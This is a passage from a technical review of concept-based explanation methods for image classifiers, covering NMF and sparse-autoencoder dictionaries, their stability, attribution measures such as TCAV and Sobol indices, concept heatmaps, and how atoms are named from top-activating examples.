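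Fel and colleagues compared PCA, NMF and clustering on the penultimate layer of three networks, using ten ImageNet classes. For ResNet50, the relative reconstruction error was 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for clustering. The share of zeros in the codes was 0% for PCA, 44% for NMF and 95% for clustering. They also repeated the extraction on different subsets of the pictures and measured how much the atoms changed. PCA was the least stable, at 0.38, compared with 0.14 for NMF and 0.08 for clustering.

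They prefer NMF as a compromise because it reconstructs almost as well as PCA and still allows combinations of parts. But an error of 0.57 is large, so any explanation built on these atoms leaves out much of what the layer computed.

### How CRAFT finds its atoms

The "dirt" and "ski pants" atoms came from CRAFT, which builds a separate dictionary for each class:

1. Collect the pictures to which the classifier gives the label, whether or not the label is correct.
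2. Cut random crops from them and enlarge each crop to the size of a full picture.
3. Run the crops through g and, in a convolutional network, average the activations over all positions.
4. Apply NMF to the resulting table to get the dictionary V and a code for each crop.
5. For a new picture, keep V fixed and find the non-negative code u that minimises ½‖g(x) − uVᵀ‖².

The first step uses the labels the classifier assigns because the aim is to explain the classifier. A dictionary learned only from correctly labelled pictures could miss the cues behind the classifier's mistakes.

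The crops avoid a problem in ACE, which cuts out irregular segments and fills the space around them with a fixed value. The network may respond to this fill, as it did to the black squares in the experiments on missing pixels. Most current networks are trained on crops, so a crop is a more typical input.

Because CRAFT averages over positions, it gives grass at the top of a picture the same atom as grass at the bottom. According to Fel and colleagues, an earlier method that factorised the feature maps without averaging could treat the two as different concepts. Averaging discards location, which CRAFT later recovers with a heatmap for each atom. CRAFT ranks the atoms by importance using Sobol indices, which come from sensitivity analysis.

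With V fixed, the fifth step is a non-negative least squares problem, which is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. The factorisation in the fourth step is NP-hard to solve exactly, and the usual alternating algorithm finds only a local minimum. Different pairs of U and V can also fit equally well. Fel and colleagues observed little variation between runs but acknowledge that the answer is not guaranteed to be unique. The method also needs enough pictures of the class to learn from.

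With twenty atoms per class, the dictionaries for ImageNet's 1,000 classes would total 20,000 atoms, about ten times the 2,048 activations in ResNet50's last hidden layer. Because CRAFT learns each class's dictionary separately, nothing links a "grass" atom for one class to a "grass" atom for another.

### Splitting an unclear atom

Some atoms combine crops that seem to have nothing in common. According to Fel and colleagues, this happens because the classifier's last layers separate the classes by merging the activations of all pictures in each class, which also blends different concepts together.

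CRAFT therefore returns to an earlier layer, where the concepts may still be separate. It takes the 10% of crops with the largest coefficients for the unclear atom, computes their activations at the earlier layer and applies NMF again. The new atoms may be the concepts that the later layer merged. Repeating the step at still earlier layers builds a tree of atoms for the class.

In tests, people found the new atoms somewhat easier to recognise as coherent, but this does not show that the classifier uses the distinction between them. If the later layer has merged two patterns completely, the rest of the network can no longer respond to them differently.

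### Sparse autoencoders

In 2017, Qi and colleagues made an early case for explaining image classifiers with an autoencoder. Their Sparse Reconstruction Autoencoder, which they also tested with people, compresses a layer's activations into a few numbers that must be enough to recover the classifier's prediction. It is called sparse because it has to reconstruct only part of the activations. Current sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead try to reconstruct all of the activations, using only a few of their many atoms for each input.

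An SAE consists of an encoder, which computes the code u, and a decoder, which turns the code back into activations:

u = σ(W(a − b₀) + b)

â = Vu + b₀

Here σ is a function that sets many entries to zero, W holds the encoder's weights, and b₀ and b are constants learned in training. The columns of V are the atoms. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

‖a − â‖² + λR(u) + an auxiliary term

R penalises codes that are not sparse, for example by adding up the absolute values of the coefficients, as LASSO does. Some versions fix the number of active atoms, so they don't need this penalty. The auxiliary term discourages dead atoms, which are not active for any input.

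LASSO solves a new optimisation problem for every input, whereas a trained SAE computes the code in one pass. The SAE's code is usually not the best one for the dictionary, but the method scales. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) used tokens from DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, and each pass through ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures supplied more than 250 million of them. Each token gets its own code, but all classes share one dictionary, so researchers can check whether the same atom appears in pictures of shovels and of skiers.

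### Different encoders

The main kinds of SAE differ in how they select atoms. A ReLU encoder keeps every positive coefficient. A negative constant in b can remove small coefficients, but it lowers the remaining ones by the same amount. A TopK encoder keeps only the k largest coefficients. A JumpReLU encoder keeps the coefficients above a threshold without changing their size.

The SAE in *From Flat to Hierarchical* replaces the single pass with the steps of matching pursuit, applied to the activations.

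The following table shows the four encoders applied to a layer with two neurons and activations (1, 0.2). The atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.707, 0.707). For simplicity, the encoder's weights equal the atoms and the constants are zero.

| Encoder | Coefficients of the three atoms | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1, 0.2, 0.85 | (1.6, 0.8) |
| TopK with k = 2 | 1, 0, 0.85 | (1.6, 0.6) |
| JumpReLU with threshold 0.9 | 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) |
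| Matching pursuit, two steps | 1, 0.2, 0 | (1, 0.2) |

ReLU and TopK overshoot because they calculate each coefficient without subtracting what the other atoms already account for. Training reduces the overshoot by making the encoder weights differ from the atoms. The overshoot is also smaller when the atoms are nearly perpendicular, because they overlap less than these do.

Two other variants are BatchTopK and the Matryoshka SAE. BatchTopK applies the limit on active atoms to a whole batch of inputs, so a complicated picture can use more atoms than a simple one. A Matryoshka SAE trains nested dictionaries. The first few atoms must reconstruct the activations on their own, then a larger group that includes them must do the same, and so on. This encourages the early atoms to be general and the later ones to be more specific.

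*From Flat to Hierarchical* tested how well SAEs recover a hierarchy of concepts. The artificial data had 11 general concepts, three of which had three more specific concepts each. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs pulled the specific atoms towards their general ones. Matryoshka SAEs kept the two levels apart but made atoms on the same level point away from each other. Matching pursuit recovered the structure both between and within levels, as long as the concepts on each level did not overlap too much.

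On four pretrained vision models, including DINOv2 and an ordinary vision transformer, matching pursuit also explained more of the variance with the same number of active atoms. Its reconstruction error never rises as it adds atoms, so the user can choose after training how many to use. A TopK SAE trained for one value of k can get worse when the user raises k. However, matching pursuit must run its steps one after another, and its greedy search can make a poor choice early on.

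### What an encoder can recognise

An encoder also limits which concepts a single atom can represent. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives these limits from the set of activations that make an atom active. For ReLU and JumpReLU, that set is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose weak activity in some direction means one concept and strong activity in the same direction means another. An atom that is active for the weak pattern is also active for the strong one, so it cannot represent the first concept alone.

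TopK keeps only the most strongly activated atoms for each input, so the boundary of the region where an atom is active depends on the other atoms and has a more flexible shape. But TopK keeps the same number of atoms for every input, even though some concepts may vary in many more ways than others.

Hindupur and colleagues tested both limits on artificial data. They used the F1 score to measure how well the best atom matched a concept. The score is 1 when the atom is active for all examples of the concept and for nothing else. ReLU and JumpReLU scored 1 on a concept that a flat boundary could separate from the rest, but at most 0.5 on a concept that a flat boundary could not separate. In another test, five concepts varied in 6 to 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a concept's variance only when k exceeded that concept's number of dimensions.

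They also designed SpaDE, an SAE that measures the distance from the activations to a set of learned points, so each atom can cover a bounded region and the number of active atoms can vary. SpaDE scored 1 on both concepts in the first test. On DINOv2 activations for ten ImageNet classes, its best atoms matched the classes more closely than those of the other SAEs, and a few matched perfectly, such as those for "tench" and "gas pump".

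Such a match is useful for finding a class but does little to explain why the classifier chose it. An atom that is active for every gas pump and nothing else provides no more information than the label. Hindupur and colleagues argue that the choice of SAE determines in advance which concepts can appear, so a concept's absence from the dictionary is weak evidence that the network lacks it. They do not present SpaDE as the best choice for every network.

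### Dictionaries that change from run to run

Training starts from random numbers, and two SAEs that differ only in those numbers can learn different atoms. Fel, Lubana and colleagues measured this by pairing each atom vⱼ of one dictionary with an atom v′ⱼ of the other so that the average similarity is as high as possible:

stability = (1/K) Σⱼ vⱼ · v′ⱼ

K is the number of atoms. All atoms have length 1, so identical dictionaries score 1. The next table gives results for dictionaries of 2,000 atoms trained on DINOv2, with four runs per method. Semi-NMF and convex NMF are versions of NMF that accept negative activations.

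| Method | Variance explained | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 83.9% | 0.710 |
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.542 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 89.9% | 0.539 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.925 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 |

The SAEs reconstructed the activations much better than the NMF methods but were far less stable. In one example, the second most important atom for "rabbit" had a similarity of only 0.58 to its closest match in another run. Two people could therefore explain the same label in the same network with different sets of atoms, and they could not use reconstruction error to choose between the two sets.

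Fel and colleagues interpret a score near 0.5 to mean, as a first approximation, that half the atoms reappear and the other half are new. An average cannot establish this, because it would be the same if every atom had rotated by about 57 degrees. The dictionaries are still related, since a rough calculation suggests that random directions in DINOv2's 768 dimensions would score only about 0.1.

Rocchi and colleagues see the instability as part of a more general problem. Many dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations equally well, and the training objective does not determine which one is meaningful. Changing the sparsity, dictionary size or training schedule can also produce a different dictionary with a similar error.

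### Tying the atoms to the data

An ordinary SAE can place an atom anywhere in activation space, even in a direction that no picture comes near. The Archetypal SAE requires every atom to be a weighted average of real activations. Averaging over all of them would be too slow, so Fel and colleagues first summarise the data by 32,000 cluster centres cᵢ. In the relaxed version, atom j is

vⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢcᵢ + rⱼ

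The weights wⱼᵢ are non-negative and add up to 1. The correction rⱼ lets the atom move slightly away from the average, and a setting δ limits the correction's length. Training adjusts the weights and the corrections but leaves the centres fixed. The constraint affects only the decoder, so it works with any of the usual encoders.

The relaxed version raised the stability of a TopK SAE from 0.542 to 0.927 and still explained 89.3% of the variance. Its atoms also lay much closer to real activations.

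High stability shows that the result is reproducible but does not show that it is right, since a method that always returned the same arbitrary atoms would score 1. In the published code, each atom starts at one of the cluster centres, so runs with the same centres start from the same dictionary, which may explain some of their agreement.

In *ClasSAE*, Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) guide the atoms with class labels instead. Their SAE learns the atoms and which classes each one belongs to at the same time, and training rewards it for using atoms that belong to the picture's class. They suggest that a lack of outside guidance partly explains the failures of ordinary SAEs, including instability, but they did not test this directly. The labels make the dictionary less independent as evidence, since atoms may line up with classes only because training rewarded it.

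### Choosing the layer and the number of atoms

Most methods use a layer near the output. Fel, Boutin and colleagues compared several stages of ResNet50 and found that extracting atoms and measuring their importance both generally worked best at the last stage. In the penultimate layer, the raw class score is a weighted sum of the activations, so one can calculate exactly how much each atom adds to it. But different concepts are also most likely to have merged by this layer, so it shows which combinations of evidence lead to the score. An earlier layer may show what those combinations consist of.

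The number of atoms varies widely between papers. Hindupur and colleagues used 200 for the ten-class experiment, and *From Flat to Hierarchical* used 25 times as many atoms as the layer has dimensions. A larger dictionary can describe finer details but may split one concept among several atoms.

Adding atoms does not necessarily bring the dictionary closer to what the classifier uses. Fel, Lubana and colleagues scored how closely each class's final-layer weights matched the most similar atom, with 1 meaning the same direction. On ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, the average score of a TopK SAE stayed at about 0.17 as the dictionary grew from 512 to 32,000 atoms, while that of a relaxed Archetypal SAE rose from 0.12 to 0.56. However, this comparison favours atoms that stand for whole classes. If the "shovel" direction is the sum of the directions for a handle, a blade and dirt, a dictionary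 of useful parts could get a low score.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

CRAFT passes the reconstructed activations to h, so it explains the score of the reconstruction. As with codes of the image, this score can differ from the original score even when the reconstruction error is small. Suppose the activations are (1, 0.2), the reconstruction is (1, 0), and the class score is 5 times the second activation. The reconstruction preserves 96% of the squared length of the activations, but the score falls from 1 to 0.

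The SAEs with the best reconstruction in the stability comparison left about 10% of the variance unexplained. Stępień and colleagues cite findings that much of an SAE's residual is linearly predictable, which suggests it contains structure the dictionary missed. One can check for this problem by running h on both the original and reconstructed activations and comparing the scores. DictXAI's solution, keeping the residual as an extra atom, would also work here.

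### Concepts that are not single directions

A direction can represent how much of something is present, but some properties, such as hue, do not vary in amount. Hue runs in a circle from red through green and blue back to red. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found such curved shapes in the activations of the language model Llama 3.1 8B, including a ring for the days of the week. Moving the activations along these shapes changed the model's output smoothly, which suggests that the model uses them.

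An SAE can represent a curve in two ways. A small, fixed group of atoms can span the space that contains the curve, with coefficients that vary along it. Or each atom can cover one short stretch of the curve. Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on Llama and found a mixture of the two. Each curve was shared by far more atoms than its dimensions required, and these atoms overlapped. For calendar years, some atoms responded to the last digit and so activated every ten years, while others indicated the decade.

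Curves could explain some of the instability between runs. For example, four atoms pointing up, down, left and right can reproduce every point on a circle in two dimensions exactly, using non-negative combinations of neighbouring atoms. If another run rotates all four atoms by 45 degrees, they work just as well, but the stability score between the two runs is only 0.71. Bhalla and colleagues propose this kind of explanation but do not measure how much of the instability curves account for.

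The evidence for image networks is more tentative. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), a study of DINO, proposes that each token is a mixture of a few landmarks, such as "rabbit" among animals, "brown" among colours and "fluffy" among textures. A concept would then be a region between landmarks, which a single direction could only approximate.

If a classifier represents a property in this way, an explanation that lists atoms one by one can mislead. The atom for one stretch of a curve may look like a separate concept, and removing it may barely change the score because its neighbours partly cover the same stretch. Bhalla and colleagues recommend looking for groups of atoms that tend to be active together or exclude each other. On Llama, their method recovered known groups, including those for temperature and colour. They regard the method as a workaround because atoms that respond to several concepts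 blur the boundaries between groups.

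## Measuring how much each atom counted and where it lies in the image

The code of a picture records how much of each atom its activations contain, but not whether the rest of the network used that atom. A user who treats every active atom as a reason for the label may accept the St Bernard's "grass" atom without checking further. Explaining the label requires a second step that connects the code to the class score.

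The connection runs through h, the part of the network after the coded layer. Running h on the reconstruction instead of the original activations gives a score that depends only on the code u:

s(u) = h(uVᵀ)

As in DictXAI, an attribution method can then treat the coefficients as inputs. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) argues that concept-based methods had implicitly been using attribution methods this way.

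### TCAV

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced, starts from a concept chosen by a person. After the network has finished training, the user collects example images of the concept, such as stripes, and a set of random images. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their activations. The direction perpendicular to its boundary becomes the concept's vector v, and TCAV measures the slope of the class score in that direction:

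slope = v · ∇h(a)

A positive slope means that moving the activations slightly towards the concept would raise the score. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021), a study of adversarial attacks on concept-based tools, describes a version that averages the slopes over all images the network assigns to the class. A t-test then compares the result for the concept with that for random images, because even a meaningless direction usually has some slope.

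TCAV can only test concepts that someone has thought of and has pictures for. ACE avoids this limit by using learned directions in place of v. The slope of s along coefficient uᵢ is the dot product of atom vᵢ with the gradient of h, so TCAV's measure is the plain gradient applied to a code, and it too measures sensitivity rather than contribution. Fel and colleagues add in their CRAFT paper that the gradient gets noisier the farther the layer is from the output.

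### Sobol indices

CRAFT therefore replaces slopes with larger changes. It multiplies each coefficient uᵢ by its own random number Mᵢ between 0 and 1, runs h on the result and records the score Y = h((u ⊙ M)Vᵀ). The total Sobol index of atom i is

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all masks except Mᵢ)] / Var(Y)

The numerator is the variance of the score when only Mᵢ varies, averaged over the possible values of the other masks. The denominator is the score's variance when all the masks vary. An index of 0 means that scaling the atom does not change the score, however the other atoms are scaled.

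Suppose a code has two atoms with a coefficient of 1 each and h computes min(u₁ + u₂, 1), as in the two-pixel example. Occlusion and the gradient again give 0 for both, but random masks sometimes weaken both atoms together, which shows that they matter. Each atom alone accounts for 40% of the variance and their interaction for the other 20%. The total index counts the interaction for both atoms, so each gets 0.6 and the indices add up to 1.2.

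If h instead computes max(0, u₁ + u₂ − 1), which is zero if either atom is removed, each index is again 0.6. A Sobol index can therefore detect redundant atoms, but it cannot distinguish them from atoms that are needed together. It also has no sign, so an atom that counts against the class can rank as highly as one that supports it.

Fel and colleagues compared the Sobol and TCAV measures of importance on 100,000 ImageNet pictures. When they removed a ResNet50's atoms in order of importance, the score fell faster with the Sobol ranking. The same was true when they extracted the atoms with PCA or two other methods instead of NMF.

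### When the measures agree

In many networks, the raw class score is a weighted sum of the penultimate layer's activations plus a constant. Each atom at that layer therefore has a fixed weight, which is the amount that one unit of it adds to the score. For example, if a picture has the code (2.0, 0.5, 0), the atom weights are 0.4, −1.0 and 3.0, and the constant is 0, then multiplying each coefficient by its weight gives contributions of 0.8, −0.5 and 0. The next table compares several importance measures, with a code of zeros as the reference.

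| Measure | What it computes for atom i | First atom | Second atom | Third atom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, as in TCAV | Slope of s along uᵢ | 0.4 | −1.0 | 3.0 |
| Gradient times input | uᵢ times the slope | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | uᵢ times the average slope from the zero code to u | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Occlusion | Fall in s when uᵢ becomes 0 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Shapley value | Average change in s when atom i joins the others | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0 |
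| RISE | Average s with atom i complete and the others scaled at random | 0.55 | −0.10 | 0.15 |
| Total Sobol index | Share of variance involving atom i | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0 |

The gradient ranks the third atom first, although the picture contains none of it. The Sobol index ranks the second atom above the third because it ignores the sign of the contributions. RISE puts the atoms in the same order as their contributions, and the remaining measures equal the contributions.

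Fel and colleagues prove this agreement in *A Holistic Approach*. They show that gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE all rank atoms optimally when the code is of the penultimate layer. No other order lowers the raw score faster when atoms are removed, or raises it faster when they are added. The methods also get a perfect result on a test that removes random groups of atoms, because the change in the score correlates exactly with the sum of the group's importance values. The appendix gives Integrated Gradients an extra factor of one half, which contradicts completeness but does not affect the ranking.

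The result depends on h being linear, so it does not extend to earlier layers. It also concerns only the raw score, and an atom that raises every class's raw score equally has no effect on the probabilities, however large its contribution. The theorem takes the dictionary as given, so the ranking can be optimal even when the atoms are poor.

The contributions in the example add up to 0.3. If the network's actual class score is 0.6, the remaining 0.3 comes from the residual, and the atoms leave half the score unexplained. If the last layer adds a constant, the unexplained part includes that too. Reporting only the atoms' contributions would hide this gap, since they add up exactly to the reconstruction's score.

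### Other references and other totals

At earlier layers the measures can disagree, and the choice of reference matters again. A code of zeros decodes to a layer with no active neurons under NMF, which no photograph is likely to produce, and to the learned constant b₀ under an SAE. The later layers may respond to either in ways that have little to do with an atom being absent.

Shapley values can also measure a concept's importance across a dataset, rather than its share of one picture's class score. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes a method called ConceptSHAP, which scores how completely a set of concepts accounts for the network's predictions and divides that score among the concepts. The concepts' values add up to the completeness score. A variant does the same for a single class.

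Fel and colleagues use the importance values of single pictures to describe a whole class. They call an atom prevalent if it is often the most important one in a picture, and reliable if the network usually labels those pictures correctly. For "lemon", the atom for peel texture was the most important in 90% of the pictures. When the most important atom was the one for a pile of round, yellow objects, the network was right only 40% of the time.

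The same values can be used to group mistakes by their apparent cause. For example, the network labelled an orange "lemon" because of its peel, and a cathedral roof "lemon" because of its wedge shape. Averaging the values for each class would hide these differences.

### Finding an atom in the image

Because an importance value does not show where an atom lies in the image, CRAFT also computes a concept attribution map, which is a saliency map for one atom's coefficient instead of the class score. For the class "chain saw", for example, separate maps can locate the engine, the blade and the operator's jeans.

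Gradient-based maps need to know how the coefficient changes with each pixel. Backpropagation can compute how the activations a change, but CRAFT obtains the code from a solver that runs until it finds the best non-negative fit. Differentiating through all the solver's steps would be expensive. The implicit function theorem avoids this by using conditions that the finished code must satisfy. If these conditions have the form F(u, a) = 0, then

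∂u/∂a = −(∂F/∂u)⁻¹ ∂F/∂a

With a fixed dictionary, the conditions require the residual to be perpendicular to every atom in use and unused atoms to have a coefficient of 0. The formula gives the change in u that keeps these conditions true when a changes slightly.

For example, in a two-neuron layer with atoms (1, 0) and (0.707, 0.707) and activations (a₁, a₂) = (1, 0.2), the best code is 0.8 of the first atom and 0.28 of the second. While both atoms are in use, the first coefficient equals a₁ − a₂, so its gradient is (1, −1). Raising the second neuron's activation lowers this coefficient because the diagonal atom then accounts for more of the first neuron's activation. The first atom's dot product with the activations has gradient (1, 0), so it doesn't reflect this effect.

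If the activations are (0.2, 1) instead, the code contains only the diagonal atom. The first coefficient stays at 0 under small changes in the activations, so its gradient map is blank. An ordinary matrix inverse, without the non-negativity constraint, would give the first atom a coefficient of −0.8.

Multiplying ∂u/∂a by the gradient of the activations gives the derivative of the coefficient with respect to each pixel, which allows the use of Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or any other gradient method. Occlusion and RISE do not need the theorem, because they only recompute the code for each altered image.

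This step is simpler with an SAE because the encoder is a small network that backpropagation can pass through. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) applies Grad-CAM to an SAE coefficient and calls the result Grad-FAM. Because these coefficients can be negative, the method shows the magnitude of the combined feature maps instead of setting negative values to zero. On a photograph of a golf ball, the map for one atom covered the ball's surface, and the maps for two others marked parts of the club.

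A map of this kind shows where the network detected an atom, even if that place had no influence on the label. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) therefore provides two maps. A concept activation map marks where a concept is strongly present, and a concept relevance map shows how much the concept indicates the class. A concept in MCD can span several directions, which the method finds by clustering activations and taking the main directions of variation within each cluster.

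### A saliency method inside the explanation

A concept-based explanation of one picture may use attribution twice, first to score the atoms and then to locate them, and it can have the same faults as saliency maps at both steps. The slope of the class score with respect to an atom can be zero because the score has reached its maximum, even if the atom contributed to it. A Grad-CAM map of an atom is as coarse as one of a class. Masking the picture with black squares can create the texture that an atom detects.

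No layer of an ordinary deep network makes both the atoms' contributions and their locations in the image exact. Near the output, h is linear, so the contributions are easy to calculate, but locating the atoms in the image means tracing them back through almost the entire network. Atoms in an early layer are easier to locate, but their contributions are harder to calculate because most of the network's nonlinear computation lies between them and the score.

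If a map for an atom labelled "ski pants" highlights snow, the atom may stand for a winter scene, or the label may be right and the saliency method may have put the atom in the wrong place. Comparing maps from two saliency methods can help show which is the case, but agreement between them is not conclusive because both may share a fault.

### Changing a code and running the network again

One way to check an importance value is to change a coefficient and run the rest of the network. Adding the change to the original activations leaves the residual intact:

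a′ = a + (u′ᵢ − uᵢ)vᵢ

In the example with a class score of 0.6, changing the second coefficient from 0.5 to 0 raises the score to 1.1, as expected from its contribution of −0.5. At an earlier layer, attribution is only approximate, so the actual score can differ from the expected one, and measuring it provides new information.

Flovik tested edits on a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, both trained further on ten ImageNet classes. One version adds a multiple of an atom's direction to the activations of every picture, and the network then computes the label as usual. The main version changes the weights of the last layer permanently:

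w′ᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ × max(0, 1 − α|cⱼ|)

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight connecting neuron j to class i, cⱼ is the atom's value for that neuron, and α is the strength of the edit. Replacing the minus sign with a plus strengthens the atom's neurons instead of suppressing them.

Suppressing the main "church" atom in either version reduced the accuracy for churches to nearly zero and changed little for the other classes. In a picture of a church and a golf ball, the weight edit changed the label from "church" to "golf ball". The effect of the edit was consistent across ten SAEs with different starting values, although the atoms varied.

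These results show that the direction matters to the class. They are weaker evidence that the atom is a part the network uses, because the atom was nearly specific to churches and therefore close to being the label itself. Flovik also adapted ROME, a method for editing language models, to compute a weight change from the activations of a single church picture. This edit disabled the class just as well without using any atoms.

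Changing the strength of an atom that responded to towers revealed effects that neither a list of active atoms nor a heatmap would show. Suppressing the atom lowered the accuracy for petrol pumps but had little effect on churches, and strengthening it raised the accuracy for petrol pumps. Flovik suggests that the network relies on the tower pattern to recognise some old, column-shaped pumps, whereas a church offers other evidence such as stained glass. The accuracy for chain saws changed slightly in the opposite direction, so the pattern seems to count against that class.

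The weight edit weakens neurons according to how strongly they take part in the chosen atom, so it can also weaken the contributions of other atoms that share those neurons, even in a picture where the chosen atom is absent. Changing the atom's coefficient in the activations is a more direct test, though a large change can produce activations that no real picture would.

Flovik also calculates how strongly one must suppress an atom before a picture's raw score, without the constant, falls to zero:

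α_crit ≈ Σⱼ wᵢⱼaⱼ / Σⱼ |cⱼ|wᵢⱼaⱼ

A low value means the class depends heavily on that atom's neurons. The formula assumes that no weight reaches zero before the score does. This was mostly true for the ResNet but not for the transformer, where one has to find the threshold by trying different strengths. The method also worked on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, but with more side effects because the classes shared more atoms.

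### ConEx

Instead of drawing a separate map for each atom, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, combine concepts and saliency in one heatmap. ConEx is not a sparse-coding method. A language model proposes visual attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak" for a hornbill, and a segmentation model looks for them in the pictures. ConEx keeps attributes that occur often enough and cover enough of the object. For each one, it subtracts the average activations of 100 segments showing other concepts from the average of 100 segments showing this one. The difference serves as the concept's direction. For class c, the final map is

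map = Σₖ wₖ × Mₖ × Lₖ, where wₖ = (p − p₋ₖ) / p

Mₖ maps where concept k is present, with values between 0 and 1. Lₖ is the LRP relevance for the class, counting only neurons that respond positively to the concept. The weight wₖ is the relative fall in the class probability when the concept's region is set to zero. For example, a drop from 0.8 to 0.6 gives a weight of 0.25. A region is bright only if the concept is present there, LRP assigns it relevance, and removing the concept lowers the probability.

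Elisha and colleagues replaced LRP with other saliency methods to see how much the choice mattered. On ImageNet pictures with a ResNet50, they used a deletion test in which a lower score is better:

| Saliency method | Alone | Inside ConEx |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 15.49 | 9.84 |
| Grad-CAM | 12.68 | 8.92 |
| LRP | not given | 8.34 |

Adding concepts improved both saliency methods that were also scored alone, but the combined maps still depended on the saliency method they used. Computing the weight wₖ also involves blanking part of the image, which can itself change what a convolutional network detects.

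Restricting the map to concepts that a language model associates with the class can also hide features the classifier relies on, such as a watermark. ConEx multiplies every relevance value by the presence of an expected concept, so it can suppress an unexpected one. Elisha and colleagues suggest that human-aligned concepts may reduce the influence of incidental background, but an explanation should show whatever the classifier relies on. A learned dictionary has no list of acceptable concepts, although it may miss the watermark for other reasons. ConEx also produces these heatmaps only for convolutional networks.

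### FaCT, a network whose contributions add up exactly

In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) argue that post-hoc methods only approximate a concept's importance and location, and may be unfaithful in either. They instead change the classifier, placing an SAE inside the network and passing only its reconstruction to the next layer. The residual is dropped, so the score depends entirely on the atoms.

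The other layers are B-cos layers, which have no added constants. A B-cos unit with a weight vector w of length 1 computes

output = (w · x) × |cos(w, x)|^(B−1)

The cosine is 1 when the input x points in the same direction as w and falls as they diverge. For any given input, the cosine is a fixed number, so the layer can be written as a matrix times x. A chain of such layers is also a matrix times the input, with a different matrix for each picture. The SAE's encoder has no added constants either. The raw class score is therefore an exact sum of atom contributions, and each atom's total activation is an exact sum of pixel contributions. In one picture of a school bus, an early "yellow" atom supplied 4.3% of the score.

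All classes share the dictionary, which helps explain confusions between them. When the network labelled a basketball picture "volleyball", atoms for balls and jerseys contributed to the scores for both classes, while other atoms contributed to only one. Adding the SAE lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than 3% compared with the original B-cos networks. Removing atoms in order of their FaCT contributions lowered the score more sharply than removing them in order of gradients or Sobol indices, especially at early layers.

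Even when contributions sum exactly to the output, a part's contribution need not equal the drop in output when that part is removed. For example, a single B-cos unit with B = 2, w = (0.707, 0.707) and input (1, 1) outputs 1.41, and each input component contributes 0.707. Removing one component also lowers the cosine from 1 to 0.707, so the output falls to 0.5, a loss of 0.91 rather than 0.707. To find the effect of removing an atom, a user still has to remove it and rerun the network.

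FaCT is also a different network, so it leaves the decisions of an existing classifier unexplained.

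## Working out what an atom stands for

An atom needs a name before it can be given as a reason for a label. If the name, such as "ski pants", is wrong, the explanation can mislead the user about why the network assigned the label, even if it ranks and locates the atom correctly.

### The strongest examples

Researchers usually name an atom by looking at the images that activate it most. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for a ConvNeXt network trained to recognise 70 families of aircraft. An SAE with 8,192 atoms coded the activations at each position of the network's last feature layer. Sharma collected the 50 test patches with the largest coefficients for each atom and described a selection of atoms by hand.

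One atom responded mainly to the struts between a biplane's wings, and another to the windows of business jets. Some atoms responded to more than one feature; the "rear landing gear" atom also responded to engines. Sharma therefore treats the names as approximate descriptions of each atom's dominant pattern.

All 50 top patches for the landing-gear atom came from Boeing 737s. The patches alone cannot show whether the atom stands for landing gear, for the 737, or for landing gear as it looks on a 737. If it stands for the 737, it adds little information beyond the label.

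Top images that look alike are also weak evidence that a dictionary has captured something real. *From Noise to Narrative* (2025) describes an SAE trained on a vision transformer's responses to images of pure noise. The pictures that most activated one of its atoms showed elephants, and those that most activated another showed cats. The noise may have activated directions that the network uses for animals, but the SAE's training images contained no animals.

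### What the top examples hide

The images that activate a unit most strongly show only a small part of what it does. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) set each neuron of a ResNet50 to zero in turn and measured how the network's accuracy and error changed on every ImageNet validation image. On average, the 15 images that activated a neuron most accounted for only 0.258% of its total effect. The top 10% of images accounted for 31%, and the top half for 77%.

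Weaker activations can also have a different meaning from strong ones. One neuron responded to snow and skiing at its highest activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Someone who saw only its top images would call it a "skiing" neuron and misread its activity in a picture of a dog. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) reports that about 85% of the neurons studied had unrelated meanings at different activation levels. Lower activations often went with more general concepts, such as buildings or sky.

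Both studies examined neurons. SAEs are trained to learn units with a single meaning, so the problem may be smaller for atoms. But Sharma's atoms had secondary uses even among their top 50 patches.

One remedy is to inspect more examples. *DUNE* (2026) points out that a larger set covers a wider range of activation strengths. Oikarinen and Weng instead describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "dog" and "pet", fitted to its whole range of activations. They test the description by using it to predict the neuron's activation on new images.

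### Synthetic images and lists of labels

Instead of searching a photo collection, one can start from noise and adjust the pixels by gradient ascent until the atom is strongly active. The result doesn't depend on which photographs are available, but an unrestricted search can produce patterns that no photograph contains, as Fong and Vedaldi found with masks.

*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) uses real images because people in earlier tests had consistently found synthetic ones harder to interpret. It scores a direction by the average similarity of the five images that activate it most. An automatic test using the same kind of similarity measure matched human choices fairly well for the early layers of a ResNet50 but less well for later ones. Such a score can identify atoms that look nameable, but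 it doesn't supply the name, and it ignores weaker activations.

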